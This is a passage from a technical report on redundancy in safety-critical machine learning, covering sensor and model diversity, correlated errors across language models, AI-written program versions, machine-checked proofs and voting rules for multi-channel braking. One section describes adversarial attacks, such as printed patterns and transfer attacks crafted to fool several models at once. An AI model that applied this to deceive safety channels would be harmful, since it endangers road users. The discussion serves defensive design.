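The last formula covers two cases. If the first model would also get the second image wrong, the second model is wrong with probability α. Otherwise, the second model may still make one of its own errors. Machida's paper ends with a shorter formula that gives 6%, but that formula does not follow from the derivation. Independent failures would give 4%.

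The calculation overstates the benefit of using separate cameras. It assumes that if the first model would get the second image right, that image is a random choice from all the images the first model gets right. But both cameras view the same scene. If fog made the first image difficult, the second image will also be foggy, and the second model is more likely to fail than the formula assumes.

Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, compared the two kinds of diversity in CARLA, a driving simulator. They either gave one model images from up to five cameras placed 30 centimetres apart, or gave one camera's images to up to five models. Their main measure was coverage, the share of objects in an average image that are detected correctly by at least one model or from at least one camera.

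| Number combined | One model, several cameras | One camera, several models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.6% | 80.6% |
| 2 | 84.5% | 90.4% |
| 3 | 86.7% | 93.2% |
| 4 | 88.6% | 95.0% |
| 5 | 90.3% | 95.6% |

Adding one different model improved coverage as much as adding four cameras. The test was somewhat biased against the extra cameras, because Nagao and Machida compared their detections with the positions of objects in the central camera's image. If an extra camera detected a car, the detection could still be counted as wrong because the car appeared too far to one side. All five cameras were also of the same type, so the experiment does not show what a different kind of sensor would add.

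Adding a different kind of sensor can remove causes of shared failure that adding more cameras would not. Radar, for example, works in the dark. But neither radar nor lidar can detect a child who is completely hidden behind a parked van. Developers can also introduce a shared cause by accident. If they copy labels from the camera images to the lidar data, anyone the labellers missed in the images will be missing from the lidar labels too.

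The way a system combines its sensors can create another dependency. Bloomfield and colleagues describe a self-driving golf cart that measured distance with both a stereo camera and lidar. It gave priority to the lidar and used the camera as a check, but only when its object recognition had detected a vehicle. The two measurements therefore gave less protection against a vehicle that the object recognition missed.

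### Changing the task

Two models trained to find people both depend on a definition of a person. A developer can avoid this by training the second model for a different task, such as identifying which parts of the road are clear. A person on a scooter may fall outside the first model's definition, but the space they occupy is not clear road. The lidar guard described earlier works on this principle and detects obstacles without a learned model.

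The new task still has to protect against the same harm. When someone steps into the road, a model that reads speed limits cannot replace one that finds people. The two tasks should also not depend on the same earlier step. In the railway system, other software looks for obstacles where the track model has marked the track. Two very different obstacle detectors would both miss a fallen tree if the track model had marked the wrong area.

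Dividing one task among specialist models does not provide redundancy. Bloomfield and colleagues report an experiment with a small radio-controlled car. One model decided whether the car was on a straight or a corner and passed the image to a steering model trained for that situation. This worked better than a single model in early tests. But only one specialist steered at a time, so nothing corrected the car when the first model chose the wrong specialist.

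### Attacks and faults during operation

An attacker can cause a model to misread an image with small, carefully chosen changes, such as a patterned sticker on a road sign. Changes designed to fool one model often fool others trained on similar data, even those with different architectures, because the models rely on similar patterns. The attacker may therefore not need access to the vehicle's own models and can develop the changes on a similar one. An attacker who knows that a vehicle uses two models can also search for changes that fool both.

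Failure rates from ordinary driving are of little use for predicting whether models will fail together under attack. A different type of sensor usually gives better protection than a different network, because a printed pattern that fools a camera model will not normally change what a radar measures.

Models can also develop faults while running, for instance if an attacker or a hardware fault changes their weights. Such faults can build up until most of the models in a group are faulty. Wen and colleagues tried to prevent this by periodically restoring each model from a protected copy. They simulated a vehicle with three sizes of the same object detector and corrupted the weights as it drove. Without restoration, the vehicle collided in 33 of 40 runs. When the system restored a model every 3 seconds, the vehicle did not collide in any of 40 runs.

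By the rule of three, 40 runs without a collision show with 95% confidence only that the collision rate is no more than about 7% per run. The simulation also greatly exaggerated the fault rate, corrupting each model after 8 seconds on average. Restoring the models less often was less effective. With 9 seconds between restorations, three of five runs on one route had collisions.

Restoration removes only damage that occurs after training, so the restored model still makes every mistake that it learned.

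### Why diversity scores can mislead

Researchers have proposed many measures of how different two models are. One of the simplest is disagreement, the share of inputs on which exactly one of the two is right. Disagreement can easily be higher just because one of the models is weak, as these invented figures show.

| Pair | First model wrong | Second model wrong | Both wrong | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
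| Two good models | 2% | 2% | 1% | 2% |
| A good model and a weak one | 2% | 20% | 1.5% | 19% |

The models in the second pair disagree more than nine times as much as those in the first, but they fail together more often. They disagree mostly because the weak model makes mistakes on inputs that the good model handles correctly.

Rosales and colleagues formed all 364 possible groups of three from 14 models and compared each group's accuracy with that of its best member. Groups whose members disagreed more tended to gain less. With majority voting, most groups did worse than their best member, since two weak models can outvote a strong one. A score based on which pixels influenced each model's answer predicted the gain better than disagreement did, but on damaged images the members' average accuracy predicted it better still. None of these comparisons measured how often all three models were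 wrong together.

A correlation score can be just as misleading. Chan and colleagues give two invented sets of results for three models on 20,000 images. All three models are wrong on 110 images in the first set and on 4,990 in the second. Yet Yule's Q, a standard measure of correlation between errors, averages −0.333 in the first set and −0.332 in the second. A developer who saw only this score would think the two sets were equally good.

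The double-fault measure is the share of inputs that both models get wrong. For one pair in Chan and colleagues' example, it rises from 0.6% in the first set to 25% in the second. This measure matters most for a system in which either channel can act, provided that the inputs represent real demands. Chan and colleagues' conclusion that pairwise scores, including this one, are less useful for reliability is therefore too sweeping.

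Coverage, the measure used by Nagao and Machida, is closer to what a safety engineer needs, but one of its two weaknesses is that it also counts objects that do not exist. Suppose an image contains ten pedestrians and two models both miss the same one, so coverage is 90%. If one of the models also reports ten pedestrians who are not there, the formula counts 20 objects with only one shared error, and coverage rises to 95% even though both models still miss the same pedestrian.

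Coverage is also calculated as if the system always chose the correct model. Of the 21 pairs tested, the one with the highest coverage had a detection score of 0.551 when the system accepted every detection from either model, lower than the 0.570 that the better model scored alone. The pair with the lowest coverage also combined two quite different architectures, so using different architectures did not guarantee good coverage.

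Nagao and Machida also measured certainty, the share of objects that every model gets right. They advise developers adding a third model to choose one that has low certainty when paired with each of the first two. Their results include exceptions, such as a candidate that had lower certainty with both existing models than two other candidates did, but added less coverage than either. Low certainty can simply mean that the new model is weak.

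Any score averaged over all inputs also depends mostly on the easy ones. Suppose two models disagree on 3% of 9,900 daytime demands and agree on all 100 night demands, 60 of which both miss. Their overall disagreement is about 3%, and nearly all of it is harmless if either model can apply the brakes. The 60 joint failures do not increase this score. Developers should therefore count joint failures separately in each difficult condition before they look at any overall score.

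### Choosing what to change on a limited budget

A developer who can make only one or two changes should first find out why the existing model fails. Suppose a review of 100 pedestrians that a camera model missed produces these results.

| Cause | Missed pedestrians | Changes most likely to help |
|---|---|---|
| Darkness or glare | 40 | A different sensor |
| Nothing similar in the training data | 25 | A search for more examples, or a different task |
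| Labelling instructions left them out | 15 | New instructions and labels, or a different task |
| Borderline image | 20 | Almost any second model |

A second copy of the same network could prevent at most about 20 of these misses. A new model with independently collected and labelled data might prevent up to 60. A radar channel that brakes for any solid object could in principle help with all 100, although it will also miss some objects.

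For most vehicles and machines, this suggests the following order:

1. Add a different sensor with a simpler task, if one can detect the hazard in time. This removes the most shared causes, and conventional software may be able to process the sensor's data.
2. Collect and label data for the conditions in which the model fails, using a separate team and separate instructions. The new data can also improve the original model.
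3. Use a different architecture, with different pretraining data if possible. This is fairly cheap once the data exist, but the developer should expect many shared errors.
4. Train extra copies from different seeds if the system needs better average accuracy or a warning when the copies disagree. The safety case should not treat the copies as independent channels.

The order depends on what caused the misses. If 80 of the 100 misses came from the labelling instructions, the developer should get new labels first, and a second sensor might not be worth its cost. The developer should also compare each option with spending the same money on one better model, which beat the vote in Chan and colleagues' tests with undamaged data.

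Before building a full second channel, the developer can run prototypes on recordings of the 100 missed pedestrians. If two candidates have similar false alarm rates, the one that detects 60 of the 100 is more useful as a backup than the one that detects 20, even if the second has a better overall score.

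## Language models in ensembles, and redundant programs written by AI

A developer who wants a second camera model may have to collect new images and train it. A second language model is easier to get, because another company will sell access to one. Suppose a plant operator has language models from three companies check every maintenance report for signs of a developing fault. The three checks are not independent, because the companies train on much of the same public text and their models often make the same mistakes.

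Language models can also write conventional software. With their help, writing extra versions of a program takes little effort, and proving mathematically how a program behaves takes much less effort than before. Both changes affect the choice between machine learning and conventional code.

### Shared errors across companies

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared how 71 language models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, and how 349 models answered 12,032 questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

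When two models in the smaller group both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would have produced agreement a third of the time. In the larger group, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Twenty models that rated how well CVs matched job descriptions in 1,800 pairs also made similar errors.

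Models agreed more often when they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies. A developer who buys the two most accurate models available may therefore get a pair with unusually similar errors.

Random choice is a low baseline, because some wrong answers are tempting to almost any reader. The agreement rate also does not show how often both models are wrong. The rate matters most in a system that compares two answers and stops if they differ. Suppose both models are wrong on the same 5% of questions, and each question has three wrong options. If the models chose among those options at random, they would give the same wrong answer on 1.7% of all questions, and the comparison would catch the other 3.3%. If they agreed on 60% of the questions they both got wrong, the comparison would miss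 errors on 3% of all questions.

Using one language model to check another has the same weakness. When Kim and colleagues had one model grade other models' answers, it overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given that answer too. The overestimate was often larger for models from the same company as the grader.

### Predicting which models fail together

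A developer choosing among dozens of models on sale may want a quick way to find a pair with different weaknesses. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested a method based on file compression. If two texts share many patterns, a compression program can store both in little more space than one. Tieman and Markou collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and used compression to measure how much each pair of models' texts had in common. They then removed the part of the result due only to how often each character appeared.

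Next, they gave the models ten unrelated sets of questions and scored how often each pair chose the same wrong answer. The score accounts for how often the other models chose each wrong answer. It is 0 when a pair agrees as often as expected by chance, and its maximum is 1. The average was 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar texts and 0.086 for those with the least similar. When they sorted the pairs by how similar their answers were in meaning, the two averages were almost equal (0.141 and 0.139).

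Pairs of models whose texts differed more tended to share fewer failures, but the relationship was weak. After allowing for the models' ability and the meaning of their answers, the rank correlation between textual difference and shared failure was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122), which accounts for about 5% of the variation between pairs. Even the pairs with the least similar texts shared more errors than chance would explain. The measure could help a developer draw up a shortlist of models, but the developer would still have to test them on the actual task.

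### Effective ensemble size

When a system averages several models' numerical estimates, an engineer can use the correlation between their errors to calculate an effective ensemble size, which is the number of independent models whose average would be equally precise. Suppose there are *k* models, each model's errors have variance σ², and the errors of every pair have correlation ρ.

1. The error of the average has variance σ² × (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ) / *k*.
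2. The average of *n* independent models would have variance σ² / *n*.
3. Setting the two equal gives:

*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, measured this correlation for models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each model estimated the probability of "yes" for 568 questions about events whose outcomes were already known. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, with a mean of 0.77. Leaving out questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training barely changed it. For three models, the formula gives:

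3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77) = 3 / 2.54 ≈ 1.2

Spiro gives the effective size as about 1.3, but that is what the formula gives for an unlimited number of such models.

| Correlation between errors | 3 models | 5 models | 10 models | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | No limit |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The formula assumes that the models' errors vary equally, that every pair has the same correlation, and that the system gives each model equal weight. It covers only the scatter of the errors, not any bias that the models share. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and averaging their estimates does not remove this bias. An engineer also cannot use the formula to calculate how often two safety channels will make a dangerous error on the same demand.

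The correlation of 0.77 also overstates how far the models shared mistakes, because Spiro defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome. If three models correctly give an event a 30% chance and it happens, each has an error of −0.7 although none made a mistake. Such chance errors raise the correlation. Chance cannot explain all of the models' error, though, since people forecasting the same events had a mean squared error of 0.084, about half that of the models. Those people may have had news that was missing from the models' prompts.

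### Redundant programs from twelve models

Cheap AI-written versions of a program provide useful redundancy only if they fail on different inputs.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages with three styles of prompt. They discarded the 41% of programs that failed basic tests and simulated majority votes among the rest. To measure the benefit, they divided the improvement from voting by the improvement that independent failures would have given:

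redundancy effectiveness = (vote − single program) / (independent vote − single program)

Each term is the share of problems solved. For example, suppose single programs solve 88% of problems on average, a vote of three solves 90%, and a vote of three would solve 93% if failures were independent. The effectiveness is then 2/5, or 0.4. The researchers estimated the figure for independent failures from the share of tests that each program failed, and treated all tests as equally hard.

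In the experiment, the share of problems solved rose from 88% with one program to 90% with three and 91% with five. The effectiveness was 0.43 with three programs and 0.44 with five, so voting gave less than half the improvement that independent programs would have given. The next table shows the results of varying one choice at a time.

| What varied | Three programs: same | Three programs: mixed | Five programs: same | Five programs: mixed |
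|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Programming language | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Prompt | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

Changing the model helped most, and changing the language helped a little. Changing the prompt made almost no difference, even though one prompt asked for an unconventional solution.

High effectiveness does not mean high reliability. The best pairing of models solved 97% of problems, while the best model alone solved 98%. These percentages appear to exclude edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows, because only about 68% of the programs that passed the basic tests also passed all the others. The programs' failures overlapped even more on edge cases.

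Nogueira and colleagues also read roughly 650 faulty programs. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying mistake. The correct answer depended on how values were arranged on a grid, but the programs used only overall quantities such as the grid's size. An assessor who saw only the test results might have thought these programs were diverse.

### The anti-missile experiment with coding agents

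Most of those twelve models were small or already old. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeats Knight and Leveson's anti-missile experiment with stronger ones. The researchers gave the original specification to coding agents, which are language models that can run and correct their own code. The agents made 69 attempts, using five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Forty-eight programs passed the original screen of 200 tests, and the researchers ran each of these on one million random inputs.

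Twenty-seven programs never failed, but the others' failures overlapped heavily. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. This comparison understates the overlap because one very poor program failed 10,469 times, which raised the expected number. The 13 programs written in Pascal had 419 joint failures, compared with fewer than 3 expected under independence. In 121 of the 210 pairs in which both programs failed at least once, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Different agent systems had written the two programs in 87 of those pairs.

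The main cause was a mistake in geometry. The program has to determine whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. If the points lie almost in a straight line, the circle through them is enormous, but a circle about as wide as the distance between the two outermost points would contain all three.

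Ron and colleagues then formed all 17,296 possible groups of three and took a majority vote in each. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and the share that never failed rose from 56% to 68%. They call these results the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. But the one poor program caused more than half of all single-program failures. Without it, the average for a single program would have been about 173, so the improvement over a typical program was much less than threefold.

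Protection against one unusually bad version is still worth having if the developer does not know which version is bad. Extra versions may be even more useful before the system goes into service. If the developers had compared the outputs of all 48 programs, those of the 27 correct programs would have differed from those of the programs that used the wrong circle. Someone could then have found and fixed the mistake, and one good program might have been enough.

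Versions written by a language model can also protect against faults in the tools used to build software. *Galápagos* (Ron, Gaspar and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to rewrite 30 existing functions and a separate program to prove that 234 of the new versions behaved exactly like the originals. If a compiler (the program that translates source code for the processor) mistranslates one version, it may translate another correctly. But a mistake in the original function would appear in every version.

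### What a machine-checked proof covers

Testing runs a program on some of its inputs. In formal verification, an engineer states a property mathematically and proves that the program satisfies it for every permitted input. A small program called a proof checker then checks each step of the proof. Such proofs used to take experts years to write, but language models now write them. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that the models' tendency to make things up does little harm here, because the checker rejects any invalid proof.

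Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports the largest demonstration so far. Anthropic and the verification company Theorem used Anthropic's model Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Claude wrote 180 million lines of proofs (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). According to РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a Ukrainian news report, Claude turned the libraries' existing fuzz tests, which run code on large numbers of generated inputs, into mathematical specifications. A separate checker called Rocq verified the proofs. The work also uncovered bugs that years of testing had missed. One, in an image decoder, appeared only with an input of about 64 megabytes and more than 2 gigabytes of memory.

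EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that each of 239 test programs finishes without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proofs apply only to inputs smaller than 64 megabytes and to single-threaded programs on one type of processor, RISC-V, with a mathematical model of the Linux operating system.

These properties matter for safety because a crash can disable a channel. But a program that ignored its input and always returned zero would have them too. A verified library for decoding lidar data might never crash and still report an obstacle 8 metres away as 80 metres away. To rule that out, someone has to write a specification of the correct distance and prove that the code meets it.

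A proof also depends on the software and hardware that the program runs on. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes tested a verified compression program and found a memory error in the supporting software of Lean, the language used for the proof. The proof checker can also have bugs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written the core of Lean's checker in several languages, so that users can check a proof with more than one version. This is a good use of N-version programming, because the rules of logic are a precise specification and a disagreement between versions only delays the result.

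Finally, the mathematical description may not match the code that runs. Anthropic and several partners built a system that proves which language model produced a reply. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that the system's developers do not guarantee that the published paper, the formal description and the running code match. Someone has to compare the formal statements with the intended design by hand.

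### The value of a written rule

Anthropic has also measured how much it helps to tell a language model what a program should do. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a test on 21 known bugs in which software broke a rule it should have followed. Claude found 8 of the bugs when researchers gave it only the code and it tried to write informal proofs that the code was correct. It found all 21 with the same method when they also gave it the rule that the code had broken. Claude may have remembered some of the older bugs from training, but memory alone is unlikely to explain the difference because both conditions used the same bugs.

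This supports the view of Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, that specification and modelling have become the bottleneck because proofs are now easier to produce. Both work for a verification company, so they have an interest in saying so, but the anti-missile program illustrates their point. A specification could require the program to answer "yes" exactly when some point lies within the given radius of all three points. No valid proof could then exist for the programs that used the wrong circle. But the original document was also ambiguous about how to compare angles in borderline cases, and some programs failed because their programmers followed the other reading. A program could have been proved correct under either reading, and only a person who knew what the system was for could have chosen between them.

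### Proof instead of extra versions

If developers can specify a function fully and prove that a program performs it, voting among several unproved versions adds little. The versions would share any error in the specification, and the proof rules out the coding mistakes that voting might have caught. Money for redundancy is then better spent on what the proof doesn't cover, for example by using a different compiler, processor or sensor, or by having a second team write its own requirements.

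Proof is also useful when a simple conventional channel backs up a learned one. In Littlewood and Rushby's bound, the probability that both fail is at most the model's failure rate multiplied by the probability that the simple channel is imperfect. Suppose the model fails on one demand in 1,000, and the simple channel has a 1% chance of containing a coding fault and a separate 0.5% chance of having a wrong specification. The bound is then about 15 failures per million demands. A proof that rules out the coding fault lowers it to 5 per million. Further proof would not lower it more, because the remaining risk is that the specification is wrong.

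How much cheaper proof helps therefore depends on how much of the task developers can specify.

| Task | What a proof could establish | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure trip | The program commands the valve to open at 2.6 bar | Whether 2.6 bar is the right limit and the sensor is accurate |
| Checking a robot arm's path | No approved path touches a mapped wall | Whether the map matches the real cell |
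| Lidar guard | The program brakes for any obstacle that its algorithm finds within stopping distance | Whether the lidar and the algorithm find every obstacle |
| Finding people in camera images | The program does not crash and returns an answer in the right format | Whether the answer is right |

For the first three tasks, verified code makes the conventional option stronger than it was even in 2025. A developer can no longer assume that verifying a conventional program would cost too much, and should get a current estimate before choosing a learned component. The Anthropic project does not establish that cost for a safety function, because its proofs show that programs do not crash, and a braking controller must also compute the right command and deliver it on time.

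Making proof easier barely helps with the last task, because no one can write a formal specification of which images contain a person. The same applies to finding flaws in X-ray images of welds and to recognising items of radioactive waste. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, notes that someone has to write formal specifications before an AI system can verify anything. A developer could have a language model write one conventional program to find people, or fifty such programs, but could judge them only by testing them on labelled images, as with a trained network. The developer can still verify the conventional software around the network, such as the code that calculates the stopping distance and applies the brakes.

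## Choosing the voting rule and the response to disagreement

A safety function can fail by doing nothing when it should act or by acting when nothing is wrong. A system with several channels needs a voting rule to turn their outputs into one decision. A rule that makes the system act more readily makes the first failure less likely and the second more likely.

### Three rules for three channels

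Suppose three channels each decide whether a vehicle should brake. Each misses an obstacle with probability *p* and calls for braking on a clear road with probability *q*. In the table, *p* = 1%, *q* = 0.1%, and the channels are assumed to err independently.

| The vehicle brakes if | Missed obstacle | Result | Needless braking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one channel calls for it | *p*³ | 1 in a million | 1 − (1 − *q*)³, or about 3*q* | 3 in 1,000 |
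| Any two call for it | 3*p*² − 2*p*³ | 3 in 10,000 | 3*q*² − 2*q*³ | 3 in a million |
| All three call for it | 1 − (1 − *p*)³, or about 3*p* | 3 in 100 | *q*³ | 1 in a billion |

The any-two rule, which engineers write as 2oo3, misses an obstacle if exactly two channels miss it or all three do. There are three possible pairs, so the probability is 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³, which simplifies to the formula in the table.

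If the channels check the road ten times a second, the vehicle would brake needlessly about 108 times an hour under the any-one rule and about once every nine hours under the any-two rule. *A Fault-tolerance Linguistic Structure for Distributed Applications* (2016) describes the same choice for three watchdogs, which are programs that raise an alarm when another program stops responding. The any-two rule is also a compromise between missed and false alarms in that case.

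An assessor should check which action requires the channels to agree. In the Gothenburg signalling system, both programs had to agree before a signal could turn green, so either one could stop a train. If both had instead been required to agree before a signal turned red, either one could have let a train through by mistake.

Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe the safety method behind BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. In a simplified example, a car brakes if any two of its camera, lidar and radar channels detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the camera misses no pedestrians, the lidar misses one and the radar misses two. Assuming the channels fail independently, Werling and colleagues calculate from these results that the vote would fail in about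 11 of every million encounters. Demonstrating that rate by testing the whole car would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure.

The hundredfold reduction in tests requires the channels to fail independently. If a shared cause defeated two channels in one encounter in 10,000, the true failure rate would be ten times as high, and a test of 1,000 encounters would probably not reveal it. Werling and colleagues assume independence only for a first analysis. Their full method measures each channel separately in each type of scenario because, for example, a stationary vehicle may be harder for several sensors to detect than a moving one.

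### The beta factor

Engineers often describe shared failures with a single number, the beta factor (β). It is the share of a channel's failures that come from causes that disable all the channels at once. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, credit K. N. Fleming with introducing it in 1975. For the any-two rule, the probability of missing an obstacle becomes:

probability of a miss ≈ β*p* + 3 × [(1 − β)*p*]²

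If each channel fails on 1% of demands and a tenth of those failures are common to all three, this gives:

(0.1 × 0.01) + 3 × 0.009² = 0.001 + 0.000243, or about 12 in 10,000

That is four times the figure for independent channels, and shared causes account for 10 of the 12 failures. Halving each channel's independent failures would reduce the total only to about 11.

The common-cause part is the same under every voting rule, as Rausand and Lundteigen point out, because the model assumes that a shared cause disables every channel. If the channels are independent, switching from the any-two rule to the any-one rule makes misses about 300 times rarer. With a β of 10%, the switch prevents only about a fifth of misses, and needless braking still becomes far more common.

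For hardware, IEC 61508 provides a checklist of 37 questions on topics such as physical separation, diversity, maintenance procedures and staff training. The total score gives a β of 0.5% to 5% for the computers that make the decision, and 1% to 10% for sensors and final elements such as valves. Rausand and Lundteigen report criticisms that many of the questions are ambiguous and that the standard does not explain the scores.

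Field data suggest that typical β values are too low even for hardware. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. It recommended values of 11% to 20%, depending on the equipment, where the industry's handbook had given 5% to 7%. The number of shared failures also varied greatly between installations. With a β of 20%, the vote in the example would fail about 22 times in 10,000.

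### Why hardware values do not fit learned models

IEC (2010) describes its method as one for hardware-related common-cause failures. Putting two computers in separate cabinets with separate power supplies protects them from fire and overheating, but not from errors caused by a gap in the training data that both models share.

Shared failures can also be much more common in learned models. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022) extends a similar scoring method to software in nuclear control systems, and the worst possible score on its table gives a β of 30%. In an average pair of the traffic-sign networks described earlier, 44% of the weaker network's errors were shared, which is higher than any value the table can give.

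Many learned models also violate the assumption that a shared cause disables every channel, because an unusual image may mislead only some of them. Suppose that in 10,000 demands, exactly two of three models miss the obstacle on 40 and all three miss it on 10. The any-two rule then fails 50 times and the any-one rule 10 times, and a single β cannot represent this difference. Developers should count both kinds of joint failure on the same demands instead of taking β from a table.

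### Voting on boxes

An object detector produces a list of labelled boxes, and two detectors rarely draw exactly the same box around an object. Before a system can count votes, it has to decide which boxes refer to the same thing. Nagao and Machida used a common procedure:

1. Put the boxes from all the models into one list.
2. Group boxes that have the same label and overlap enough. The overlap is the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.
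3. Keep a group if it contains boxes from at least one model, at least half of them, or all of them, depending on the voting rule.

The overlap threshold affects whether two detections count as agreement. Suppose two models draw boxes 100 pixels square around the same pedestrian, one 25 pixels to the right of the other. The boxes share 7,500 of the 12,500 pixels they cover together, an overlap of 0.6. Nagao and Machida required 0.5, so they would have counted this as agreement. Wen, Mendonça and colleagues, in *Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety through N-version Machine Learning Systems*, required 0.8 in a driving simulation, so their system would have counted it as disagreement. But with a low threshold, a system may treat two people standing close together as one.

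Disagreements over labels cause similar problems. If one model labels a person "pedestrian" and another "cyclist", their boxes go into separate groups, and a rule that requires agreement may discard both. For braking, it would be safer to compare the positions first and settle the label later.

Nagao and Machida combined three different models and got a detection score of 0.584 when they kept every group of detections, 0.560 when they required two models to agree, and 0.481 when they required all three to agree. The best single model scored 0.588. The highest score in the study was 0.609, which they got by requiring any two of four models to agree. The detection score combines missed objects and false detections, so a developer choosing a rule for a safety function still has to measure the two errors separately.

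### Combining numbers

If the channels estimate a number, such as the distance to an obstacle, averaging reduces random errors but lets one bad value distort the result. For example, if two channels report an obstacle at 20 and 21 metres and a faulty one reports 80 metres, the average is about 40 metres, while the median, or middle value, is 21 metres.

For three channels, using the median estimate corresponds to the any-two rule. If the vehicle brakes for anything within 30 metres, the median is below 30 exactly when at least two of the estimates are. The median therefore has the same weakness as the any-two rule, since two channels that wrongly report about 80 metres will outvote the correct one. Using the smallest estimate corresponds to the any-one rule, and using the largest corresponds to requiring all three.

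Neither method is safe when there are several good answers but nothing safe between them. If one model steers left around an obstacle and another steers right, averaging their steering commands leads straight into it. In such cases, the system should choose one complete plan and check it for collisions.

*Voting Framework for Distributed Real-Time Ethernet based Dependable and Safe Systems* (2020) notes that engineers may give more weight to sensors closer to what they measure, and that voting schemes often assume all sensors are alike. That assumption does not hold for a camera and a radar. A radar that measures distance well may deserve more weight when the system estimates distance than when it decides whether the object is a person.

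### Declining to answer

A voting system can also return no answer. *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning* (2020) describes two neural networks whose outputs must match; otherwise, the result is "undecided". Three models can also all give different answers, leaving no majority.

Abstaining turns some wrong answers into missing ones, so developers should report how often the system abstains as well as how often it is wrong. A system that abstains on every difficult image could have a low error rate but still be useless on the road.

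### Weighting votes by the harm an error could cause

Mistaking a 20 km/h limit for 70 is more dangerous than confusing two warning signs. Gao, Wen and Machida (2025), in *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, tested a voting rule that takes this difference in danger into account. They trained three networks on German traffic signs, then used half of the 12,630 test images to set the voting weights and the other half for the final test.

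They gave each possible error a severity score of 0, 1 or 10. A network's risk score was the average severity over all images, counting correct answers as 0, and its weight was inversely proportional to that risk. The weights were 0.126 for AlexNet, 0.301 for VGG16 and 0.573 for EfficientNetB0. The system then multiplied each network's confidence in each sign by the network's weight, added up the results for each sign and chose the sign with the highest total.

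| Method | Accuracy | Severe errors | Minor errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetB0 alone | 98.13% | 17 | 27 |
| Majority vote | 97.88% | 17 | 56 |
| Confidence, equal weights | 98.32% | 14 | 47 |
| Confidence, safety weights | 98.40% | 11 | 24 |

The safety-weighted method did best, but the evidence is modest. A difference of six severe errors in about 6,300 images could be due to chance. When Gao and colleagues divided the images differently, the method made 14 severe errors and EfficientNetB0 alone made 16. The comparison was also unfair to majority voting, which used the answer from AlexNet, the weakest network, when all three disagreed.

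The result also depends on who sets the severity scores. In the published examples, misreading a stop sign as "go right" has a severity of 0, although a driver who misses a stop sign may cause a serious crash.

Gao and colleagues also tried the weights without the confidence scores, so that each network cast a single weighted vote. EfficientNetB0 had more than half of the total weight, so it outvoted the other two networks even when they agreed. In the second test, the weighted vote had the same accuracy and error counts as EfficientNetB0 alone. Developers who want the other channels to be able to correct any one channel should check that none has more than half of the total weight.

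On images altered with a strong attack, the safety-weighted method made 48 severe errors and majority voting made 338. Every voting method still misread more than a third of the signs.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that confidence scores can be unreliable. In a weighted vote, one overconfident network can therefore outvote two others. Suppose two networks correctly read a 30 km/h sign with 55% confidence and put the other 45% on 80 km/h, while a third reads it as 80 km/h with 99% confidence. If the confidences are added with equal weights, 80 km/h wins by 1.89 to 1.11, although a majority vote would have been right. If two networks learned the same mistake and are both confident, the third has even less chance of correcting them.

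### Responding to disagreement

Detecting a disagreement prevents harm only if the system then does something safe. In the driving simulation, the voter gave no output when the models disagreed, and the car kept its previous speed. With one healthy and one deliberately damaged model, the car crashed in 13 of 20 runs, often because it was already close to the car in front. With two healthy models and one damaged one, it did not crash in any of 20 runs, because the healthy models could outvote the damaged one.

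The designer has four main responses to choose from.

| Response | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Stop | Stopping is safe, and there is enough distance |
| Slow down | The lower speed is safe, and the extra time will help to settle the disagreement |
| Hand over to a person | The person is alert, understands the situation and has time to act |
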